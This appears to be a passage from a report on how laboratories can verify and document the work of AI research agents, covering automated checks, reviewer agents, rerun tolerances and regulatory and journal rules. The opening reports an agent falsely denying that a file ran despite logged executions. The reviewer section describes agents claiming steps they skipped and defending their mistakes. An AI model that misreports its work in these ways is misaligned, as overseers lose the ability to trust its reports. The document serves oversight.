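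An agent's explicit denial that something happened is no more reliable than its claims of success. In a security test described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), an agent reported that a file had never run, although an independent log had recorded 19 executions.

### Six kinds of check

No single check covers the data, the code, the report and the choice of method. The table compares six checks on the mouse study.

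| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coded test on the output | A table with 600 rows instead of six | Errors its author did not anticipate |
| Matching the log against the procedure | A skipped or misplaced step | A faulty procedure |
| Reviewer agent | A false claim that the agent added up the counts | Mistakes it shares with the first agent |
| Rerunning the saved script | A figure that the saved code doesn't produce | A wrong method that gives the same answer again |
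| Rerunning the whole agent | Instructions that agents interpret in different ways | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
| Independent human reanalysis | An unsuitable method or study design | Errors already present in the raw data |

The coded test and the log comparison take little enough effort to use on every run. Code can check the format of an output and test the method on data with a known answer. For example, the laboratory could simulate data from six mice with no drug effect and run the saved script on it. A sound test should report about 5% of the genes as significant at the usual threshold.

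Version 1.2 would have a false positive rate of about 55%. It understates the standard error by a factor of 3.3, so it treats a difference of only 1.96/3.3, or about 0.6, true standard errors as significant, and chance alone often produces a difference at least that large. This test works only if the simulated cells from one mouse resemble one another. If the simulation treats all cells as independent, version 1.2 will pass.

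### The reviewer in Claude Science

A reviewer agent can compare ordinary sentences with the record, which is difficult for a conventional program. Anthropic says the reviewer in Claude Science rereads the agent's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record. It looks for mismatches, such as a result the agent never computed, a number that differs from its source file, or an approved step the agent did not complete. It also checks whether citations support the claims attributed to them.

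The reviewer does not run the analysis again. It can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method, but it doesn't judge whether the method was right for the research question. Its usefulness in the mouse study would depend on what went wrong:

- If the agent tests 600 cells and reports that it added up the counts, the claim contradicts the log and the reviewer should flag it.
- If the agent skips that step without mentioning it, the reviewer can find the omission if the step is in the approved plan.
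- If the plan itself follows version 1.2 and the agent reports its work honestly, the claims, plan and log all agree. The reviewer might still object to a conclusion about mice in general, but choosing a better test is outside its task.
- If the laboratory processed the treated and control mice on different days, the reviewer is unlikely to notice unless someone recorded the dates.

Anthropic's list of what the reviewer reads does not include the approved skill, so a laboratory should copy the skill's critical steps into the plan. It can also add its own criteria in the reviewer's settings, such as "check that the table used in the test has one row per mouse". The app applies these criteria to every review, and they cannot weaken the built-in checks. Users can create a separate specialist agent to judge the method.

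When the reviewer finds a problem, the app shows a card with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the conversation. The first agent then either corrects its work or explains why the finding doesn't apply. A person should read these explanations, because an agent that made a mistake may defend it.

An analysis with no review findings may not have been reviewed. Automatic review is on by default for Max, Team and Enterprise plans and off by default for Pro, and users can change the setting for each session. The record should therefore state whether a review took place and which parts of the work it covered.

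Phylo, the company behind the research agent Biomni, offers a reviewer whose broader task includes looking for scientific errors, incorrect use of data and missing limitations. Phylo calls the result "a critique, not a certification" and, for work intended for publication, still recommends independently recalculating the key results and having a qualified person do a final review.

### How accurate are reviewer agents?

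Anthropic's description of its reviewer doesn't include an error rate. The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who built a detector that compares an agent's report with the log of its work. On 419 reports, the detector had a macro-F1 score of 93%, which accounts for both missed problems and false alarms; a perfect score is 100%.

In the baseline, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, was given the same reports and logs but was asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It scored about 13 points lower than the detector that had a list of the kinds of false claim agents make, so a laboratory has good reason to give its reviewer a specific checklist. The test covered programming, though, and the detector did not have to judge statistical methods.

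A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms when problems are rare. A detector that caught 92% of the unfaithful reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would score about 93% on a mix like theirs. If only 2% of the laboratory's runs had a problem, the same detector would flag about 67 of every 1,000 runs, but only 18 of those flags would be correct. People who check 49 false alarms to find 18 real problems may soon ignore the reviewer.

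Errors that the reviewer shares with the first agent are more serious. Suppose an agent makes a statistical mistake in 10% of its runs. If the reviewer misses 20% of these mistakes, 2% of the runs contain an undetected mistake. But if both agents use the same model and misunderstand the same statistical rule, the reviewer might miss 80%, raising the figure to 8%. Sharing a model probably matters less when the reviewer only compares a number in the report with a number in a file.

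Han and colleagues used reviewers from several model families to check their test tasks, so that one family could catch problems another missed. This is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same published literature, including its errors. The eight models that Workman and colleagues tested did poorly on average at comparing gene activity between groups, so agreement from another of them would have been weak support for the mouse analysis.

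A confident report can also sway the reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite research in which models that judged agents' work relied on signals such as confident closing language. Han and colleagues made the model that scored their runs base its decisions on tool calls and files instead of the agent's stated intentions. The model judged each requirement separately, and did so twice.

The best way to learn a reviewer's error rate is to test it on the laboratory's own kind of work. The laboratory can plant known mistakes in some of its sound analyses, then count how many the reviewer finds and how often it objects to the unaltered analyses. Smyth and colleagues first checked that a model could find each planted defect when it saw only the relevant files, and that it no longer reported the defect after they removed it. The set of planted mistakes needs to be fairly large, because a reviewer that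 finds all of 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Why the same request can give a different answer

Rerunning the saved script tests whether the same data, code and environment still produce the figure. It can reveal a missing file, an unrecorded package or a number that someone changed by hand. Rerunning the agent is a different test, because the agent interprets the request and writes the code again. The agent can choose another method even with the same model and settings.

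One reason the same prompt can produce different outputs is that models usually choose each token partly at random. The harness can set the temperature to zero so that the model always chooses the token with the highest score, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A provider's server often processes requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions.

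The effect is tiny, but it can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. If this happened at one token in 10,000, a 5,000-token response would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one such change. Often the change would only affect a variable name, but it could also change the method. Outside the model, a connector may return new data, or two subagents may finish in a different order.

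An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports five attempts by an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 at each of 89 computer tasks. The agent always succeeded on 39 tasks, always failed on 19 and had mixed results on 31, so another attempt could easily have given a different outcome on about a third of the tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 attempts per task in simulated business work, and its best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts.

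Rerunning the agent is most useful before approval, when it can show that people or agents might read an instruction in different ways. It is poor at finding rare omissions. If an agent skips the adding-up step in 2% of runs, ten reruns have only an 18% chance of showing the omission. Putting the step into a script and requiring the agent to run it removes much of the variation.

### Setting a tolerance

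Two correct runs may not give exactly the same numbers, so a rerun needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. A common rule accepts a new value if

|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|,

where a is a fixed allowance and r is a proportion of the old value. The fixed part matters for values near zero, where a percentage would allow almost no difference.

The laboratory can set the tolerance in four steps:

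1. Rerun the unchanged analysis several times, varying only what should not matter, such as the computer.
2. Measure how much the results normally differ.
3. Work out how large a difference would change the conclusion.
4. Choose a value above the normal variation and well below that difference, and write it into the procedure before comparing any new run.

Suppose version 1.3 gives a score of 1.2 for one gene, and the laboratory reruns it with different seeds for sorting the cells. If the differences between pairs of runs have a standard deviation of 0.03, a tolerance of 0.09 covers three standard deviations. This tolerance is safe because the score would have to rise by 1.6 to reach the threshold of 2.8. The score of 4 from version 1.2 would fall far outside this tolerance and fail the check. If the seed and environment are the same, the laboratory should use a much smaller tolerance that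 allows only for rounding.

Another gene with a score of 2.75 needs more care, because a rerun score of 2.83 would be within the tolerance but on the other side of the threshold. The laboratory should report that gene as borderline instead of saying that the rerun confirmed it. A fixed tolerance can also be misleading for p-values. A tolerance of 0.01 would treat 0.001 and 0.009 as equal, although the second is nine times the first.

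If a study measures 10,000 genes and the differences follow a normal distribution, about 27 genes will differ by more than three standard deviations by chance. The procedure should therefore also state how many genes may fall outside the tolerance. If normal variation is large enough to change the conclusion, no tolerance will help, and the laboratory should report that the result is unstable.

Dong and colleagues state the required precision in the task, and their checking programs compare the agent's values with a reference solution that the agent can't see. A new research question has no reference solution, so a rerun can only test whether the answer is stable.

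### An independent human analysis

A person who starts from the raw data and the research question can challenge choices that no automated check tested. A statistician would probably ask how many mice there were before asking how many cells, and might also ask when the laboratory processed them.

The statistician should not see the agent's code or result at first, since both could influence the choice of method. A different answer doesn't prove the agent was wrong, because the 29 human teams that analysed the same soccer data also disagreed with one another.

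AIPOCH's *Claude Science Review* shows how hard such differences can be to explain, although in this case an agent did the reanalysis. Claude Science repeated a published breast-cancer study and found the same mutation rate, 9.69%, but it found 20,156 genes with different activity in tumours, compared with 3,492 in the original study. AIPOCH, which makes AI tools for medical research, attributes the mismatches to details the original study did not disclose. An error in the new analysis could also have contributed, and AIPOCH was evaluating its own test.

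With a full record, the statistician can compare the two analyses step by step after finishing and find the first table on which they disagree. This takes much longer than an automated check, so a laboratory might do it for every result that will support a major claim and for a few other runs chosen at random. If the laboratory used a reviewer agent's findings to choose those other runs, it would check only runs in which the agent had already noticed a problem.

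## What regulators, auditors and journals ask for

Whether a laboratory has to keep such a record, or show it to anyone, depends on what the analysis is for. If the mouse figure appears only in a journal article, the main rule that applies is probably the journal's policy on AI. If a similar analysis supports an application to sell the drug, the laboratory may also have to follow regulations on electronic records from the 1990s. Regulators wrote many of these rules before agents existed, and several of the newest documents explicitly exclude agents.

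### Electronic records for medicines in the United States

A US regulation called Part 11 sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. It dates from March 1997, according to the government's online edition, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail of operator actions that create, change or delete a record. Changes must not hide earlier entries, and the organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Ofni Systems, which sells audit-trail software, interprets the requirement in its guide *21 CFR 11.10(e)* as covering every user entry, edit or deletion that changes the data.

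This rule doesn't fit agents well. If an agent works through the researcher's account, the audit trail may list the researcher as the creator of a table that the agent made, so the agent should have its own account. Opening a file doesn't create, change or delete anything, so an audit trail could arguably meet the requirement and show when the results table appeared on 17 June, but have no entry for the agent reading version 1.2.

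Section 11.10(k) comes closer to covering a skill. It requires controls on the documentation for operating and maintaining a system, including an audit trail of changes to that documentation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). An inspector could reasonably treat a skill as this kind of documentation, although the FDA probably had user manuals in mind when it wrote the rule.

The requirements for signatures are easier to apply. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Each signature belongs to one individual, so an agent can't sign. The organisation also needs written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

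Part 11 applies to records that another FDA rule requires or that somebody submits to the agency. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide updated in August 2026, explains that the FDA has chosen not to enforce some of Part 11's provisions on validation, audit trails and retention. The FDA still enforces the predicate rules, which are the other rules that require the records.

For animal safety studies, the predicate rule is the FDA's 1978 regulation on good laboratory practice. It requires written operating procedures and a historical file of every revision with its date. The study director must authorise any departure from a procedure, and the laboratory must document the departure in the raw data. Under this regulation, using version 1.2 in June would have been an unauthorised departure. But the regulation excludes basic exploratory studies, and a study done only to find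 which genes respond to a drug would normally count as one.

### European manufacturing rules

The closest European counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which covers computer systems used in making medicines. The current version, from 2011, asks companies to consider, based on the risk, keeping an audit trail of changes and deletions, and to document the reason for each one. It also requires a controlled procedure for changing a system or its configuration. If an agent analysed test results from batches of a drug, a company could apply this requirement to the agent's model, skill and permissions, though Annex 11 mentions none of them.

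The European Commission has consulted on a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. According to cgmptrend's *Annex 22* (2025), a blog post about the draft, the new annex covers only models that do not adapt after deployment and always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes large language models and advises against using them in critical manufacturing tasks. In less critical tasks, a qualified person would have to make sure the output is suitable.

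ECA Academy's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* explains that the draft addresses intended use, performance measures and test data for the models it covers. The draft also provides for change control, continued monitoring and human review where necessary. A company could voluntarily apply the same provisions to an agent, but doing so would not make the agent acceptable for a critical task.

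Annex 22 was still a draft in July 2026, according to Scilife, a software vendor. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of the year. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that the regulators had finished reviewing the comments on the draft. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a revised one takes effect.

### AI evidence about medicines

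In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA guidance is not binding, even in its final form. The draft proposes a "credibility framework" with seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's task and any other evidence on the same question.
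3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

If a company used the agent's analysis as its only evidence that a drug leaves certain liver genes unaffected, the model's influence would be high, so the company would have to test the model thoroughly. The influence would be lower if an independent laboratory test also answered the same question.

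The draft is easiest to apply to a model that a company trained itself, because it calls for details of the training data and the model's design. A company that uses a hosted language model usually can't supply these details. It can instead test the agent, skill and harness together on data with known answers, but it would have to repeat at least some of the tests after changing any of the three. The draft also excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the invented mouse study.

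The FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. These are also non-binding and cover a wider range of work. One principle calls for traceable documentation of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions. Adding up the counts for each mouse is an analytical decision, so this principle fits the mouse analysis better than the older rules on electronic records. The principle doesn't specify a format for the documentation or how long to keep it.

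### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 makes automatic logging a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, although the Act has no separate rules for them. Four articles matter most for the record:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
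| 14 | The provider, when designing the system | People can understand, override and stop the system |
| 19 | The provider, for logs under its control | Keep them for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 defines the content of the logs mostly by their purpose, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from camera images. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a log could meet the requirement without naming the version of a written procedure.

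Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias. This concerns supervision while the system is in use, and doesn't require anyone to approve a statistical method in advance, as the head of the laboratory did in May.

Many research analyses fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and the Act also covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that compares gene activity in mice fits neither category. The Act separately exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An agent built on a general commercial model may not qualify for this exemption, but the four articles would still apply only if its use were high-risk.

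An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Banks and auditors

In April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk from statistical models, such as those that estimate losses on loans. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

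The guidance describes an inventory of models as common practice and largely leaves its contents to each bank. Validation, which checks whether a model works as intended, generally takes place before first use and includes documenting the main modelling choices and assumptions. The guidance sets no retention period. If an agent builds a conventional model of loan losses, the guidance covers the finished model but not the agent that chose the variables. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for the agent.

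In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that regulators would ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. Unnamed sources told Reuters that by October, US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

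On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the considerations include human approval for consequential decisions and records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions". An execution log has a similar purpose. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough when a model, its prompts or a supplier's software can change. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but examiners will probably question a bank that can't reconstruct what an agent did.

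Financial auditors have stricter documentation rules, although these too predate agents. AS 1215, the US standard for audits of listed companies, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Auditors must keep it for seven years. Once the file is closed, they may not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

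If an agent checks a company's invoices, an audit firm can meet this standard by storing the procedure, the log and the reviewer's name together. The requirement to record who did the work is awkward to apply because it was written for people. The firm should name both the agent and the employee who supervised it. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. Its main example is a tool that helps auditors select accounting entries for testing, a much narrower task than many agents have.

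### What journals require

Journals usually ask authors to state whether they used AI and to take responsibility for the result. The Journal of Clinical Investigation and its sister journal JCI Insight now require every published paper to include a disclosure statement specifying the AI tools and the tasks they were used for (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*). The editors stress that there is no penalty for using AI. PLOS, an open-access publisher, has also updated its AI policies (Routledge, 2026, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*).

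For the mouse study, "we used an AI agent to compare gene activity between groups" would name the task, and the authors could add the agent's name, but the statement would still not show whether they used version 1.2 or 1.3. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues that a statement can satisfy a journal's policy without documenting the workflow. It contrasts brief statements with studies that also reported the model version, how prompts were handled and the monitoring steps.

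Many authors don't disclose their use of AI. Bradford describes a study of more than 5,000 journals and over a million papers in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. More than 3,500 of the journals required disclosure, but most papers with signs of AI-written text contained no disclosure, whether or not the journal had a policy. The study inferred AI use from the text, so it can't show how often authors concealed the use of AI in an analysis.

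*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not but would be willing to.

Researchers may also think the rules concern only writing. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* found disclosed AI use in 3 of 1,391 documents from health technology assessment, the process by which health systems decide which treatments to pay for. It attributes most of the gap between use and disclosure to forms that ask whether AI wrote the text. A researcher whose agent chose the evidence or wrote the code could answer "no" in good faith. Asking about AI use in the analysis would fix that misunderstanding but wouldn't prevent deliberate concealment.

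Disclosing AI use matters more for agents than for writing aids, because agents can do much of a study on their own. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* reports growing agreement that scientists should disclose AI use, but continued disagreement about which contributions they should disclose.

### A record of decisions

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (PLOS Biology), Trattner (2026) argues that current disclosure statements omit the most useful information. They tell readers that researchers used AI, but not which choices it shaped. AI systems also help researchers decide what to study, so their influence can begin before there are any data. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work, which would let other people check the choices AI shaped. The proposal dates from December 2026 and is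 not a journal requirement.

The UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports on a review of 547 environmental science papers. It says the papers routinely named the AI model but almost never recorded which methods the model had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The network has an interest in this finding because it promotes its own recording protocol, but readers can easily check the finding on a few papers.

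For the mouse analysis in June, an entry with this kind of information could look like this:

```
decision: how to treat cells from the same mouse
proposed_by: agent, following compare-groups 1.2
alternatives: add up the counts for each mouse
outcome: researcher accepted the proposal unchanged
check_before_acceptance: none
```

A referee would learn more about the weakness of the analysis from these five lines than from a long list of package versions. The lines also show that the researcher had accepted the agent's choice without checking it. The harness can save the proposal automatically, but the researcher has to supply the outcome.

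*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that records such outcomes, along with the researcher's instructions in their original words and the agent's actions, choices and checks. Each piece of work has one of seven states, including "not reviewed", "reviewed by a model" and "accepted by a person". Silence never counts as acceptance, which requires a command that names either a person or a delegate and the researcher who authorised the delegate. A reviewer agent's favourable report would therefore leave the mouse figure at "reviewed by a model".

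### The cost of documentation

Researchers can spend a lot of time on records that nobody reads. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest AI use in writing a paper can produce hundreds of prompts. Researchers then have to find, organise and redact them. At one minute each, 300 prompts would take five hours, without improving the paper. Some researchers might avoid this work by not disclosing their AI use at all.

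The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that more detailed reporting will lead to more integrity in research. It argues that demanding and vague requirements have made AI use less transparent. The study of a million papers found that the policies made little visible difference, which is consistent with this argument, but it did not test whether simpler rules would work better.

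One reply is to document AI use in proportion to its effect on the findings. *Beyond integration* proposes this for research that combines numerical and interview data. Researchers would decide what to report based on its relevance to the method rather than the number of prompts. Correcting grammar would need little or no documentation, while choosing a statistical test would need much more. The International Science Council (2026) takes a similar position in its consultation on a global reporting standard, separating minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's decisions. Somebody still has to judge what is minor, and in the mouse study, an agent might describe the choice between testing cells and testing mice as a routine setting.

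Much of the work of keeping a record comes from assembling it afterwards, and a harness that logs the run as it happens avoids most of that work. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* notes that researchers may not remember exactly how they used AI, so a record left until later may be impossible to complete.

But automatically captured records can still go unread. The June manifest contained both digests, and the mouse analysis was still wrong because nothing compared them. A laboratory can limit the burden by asking who will use each item it wants people to fill in, and for what decision. It can store the automatic log in case a question comes up, and reserve people's time for approvals and the few choices that could change the conclusion.

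### The rules compared

The table lists what each set of rules requires or recommends, though several rows apply to agents only by analogy. The 1978 regulation on animal safety studies is the most relevant to the laboratory's question about versions 1.2 and 1.3, because it requires a dated history of procedures and authorisation for departures from them. None of the rules specifically requires a digest of the procedure, so a laboratory that wants one has to add it.

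| Rules | Procedure version | Tool and model version | Approval | Tamper protection | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 11 | History of changes to system documentation | Validation of the system | Signature with name, time and meaning | Audit trail that preserves earlier entries | Audit trail kept as long as the record |
| US good laboratory practice | Dated file of every revision | Records of equipment | Management for major changes, study director for departures | Part 11, for electronic records | Often 2 years after approval of the drug or 5 after submission |
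| EU Annex 11 (2011) | Controlled changes | Controlled changes, including configuration | Signature linked to the record, with time | Audit trail, according to risk | Set elsewhere in the manufacturing guide |
| EU draft Annex 22 (excludes language models) | Defined intended use | Change control | Human review where necessary | Mainly Annex 11 | Set elsewhere in the manufacturing guide |
| FDA draft framework | Testing plan and departures from it | Description of the model | Company can discuss the plan with the FDA | None of its own | None of its own |
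| FDA and EMA principles | Traceable processing steps and decisions | Management of the model over its lifetime | No set form | No set method | No set period |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider's instructions for use | Version in the provider's technical documentation | Human oversight, but not approval of a method | No set method for logs | Logs for at least 6 months |
| US bank guidance (excludes agents) | Documentation of modelling choices | Inventory, with contents left to the bank | Validation, generally before first use | None | None |
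| US audit standard AS 1215 | Description of the procedures performed | No separate item | Names and dates for the work and its review | No deletions after the file is closed | 7 years |
| Journal of Clinical Investigation | Tasks done with AI | Names of the AI tools | Authors take responsibility | None in the disclosure rule | None in the disclosure rule |
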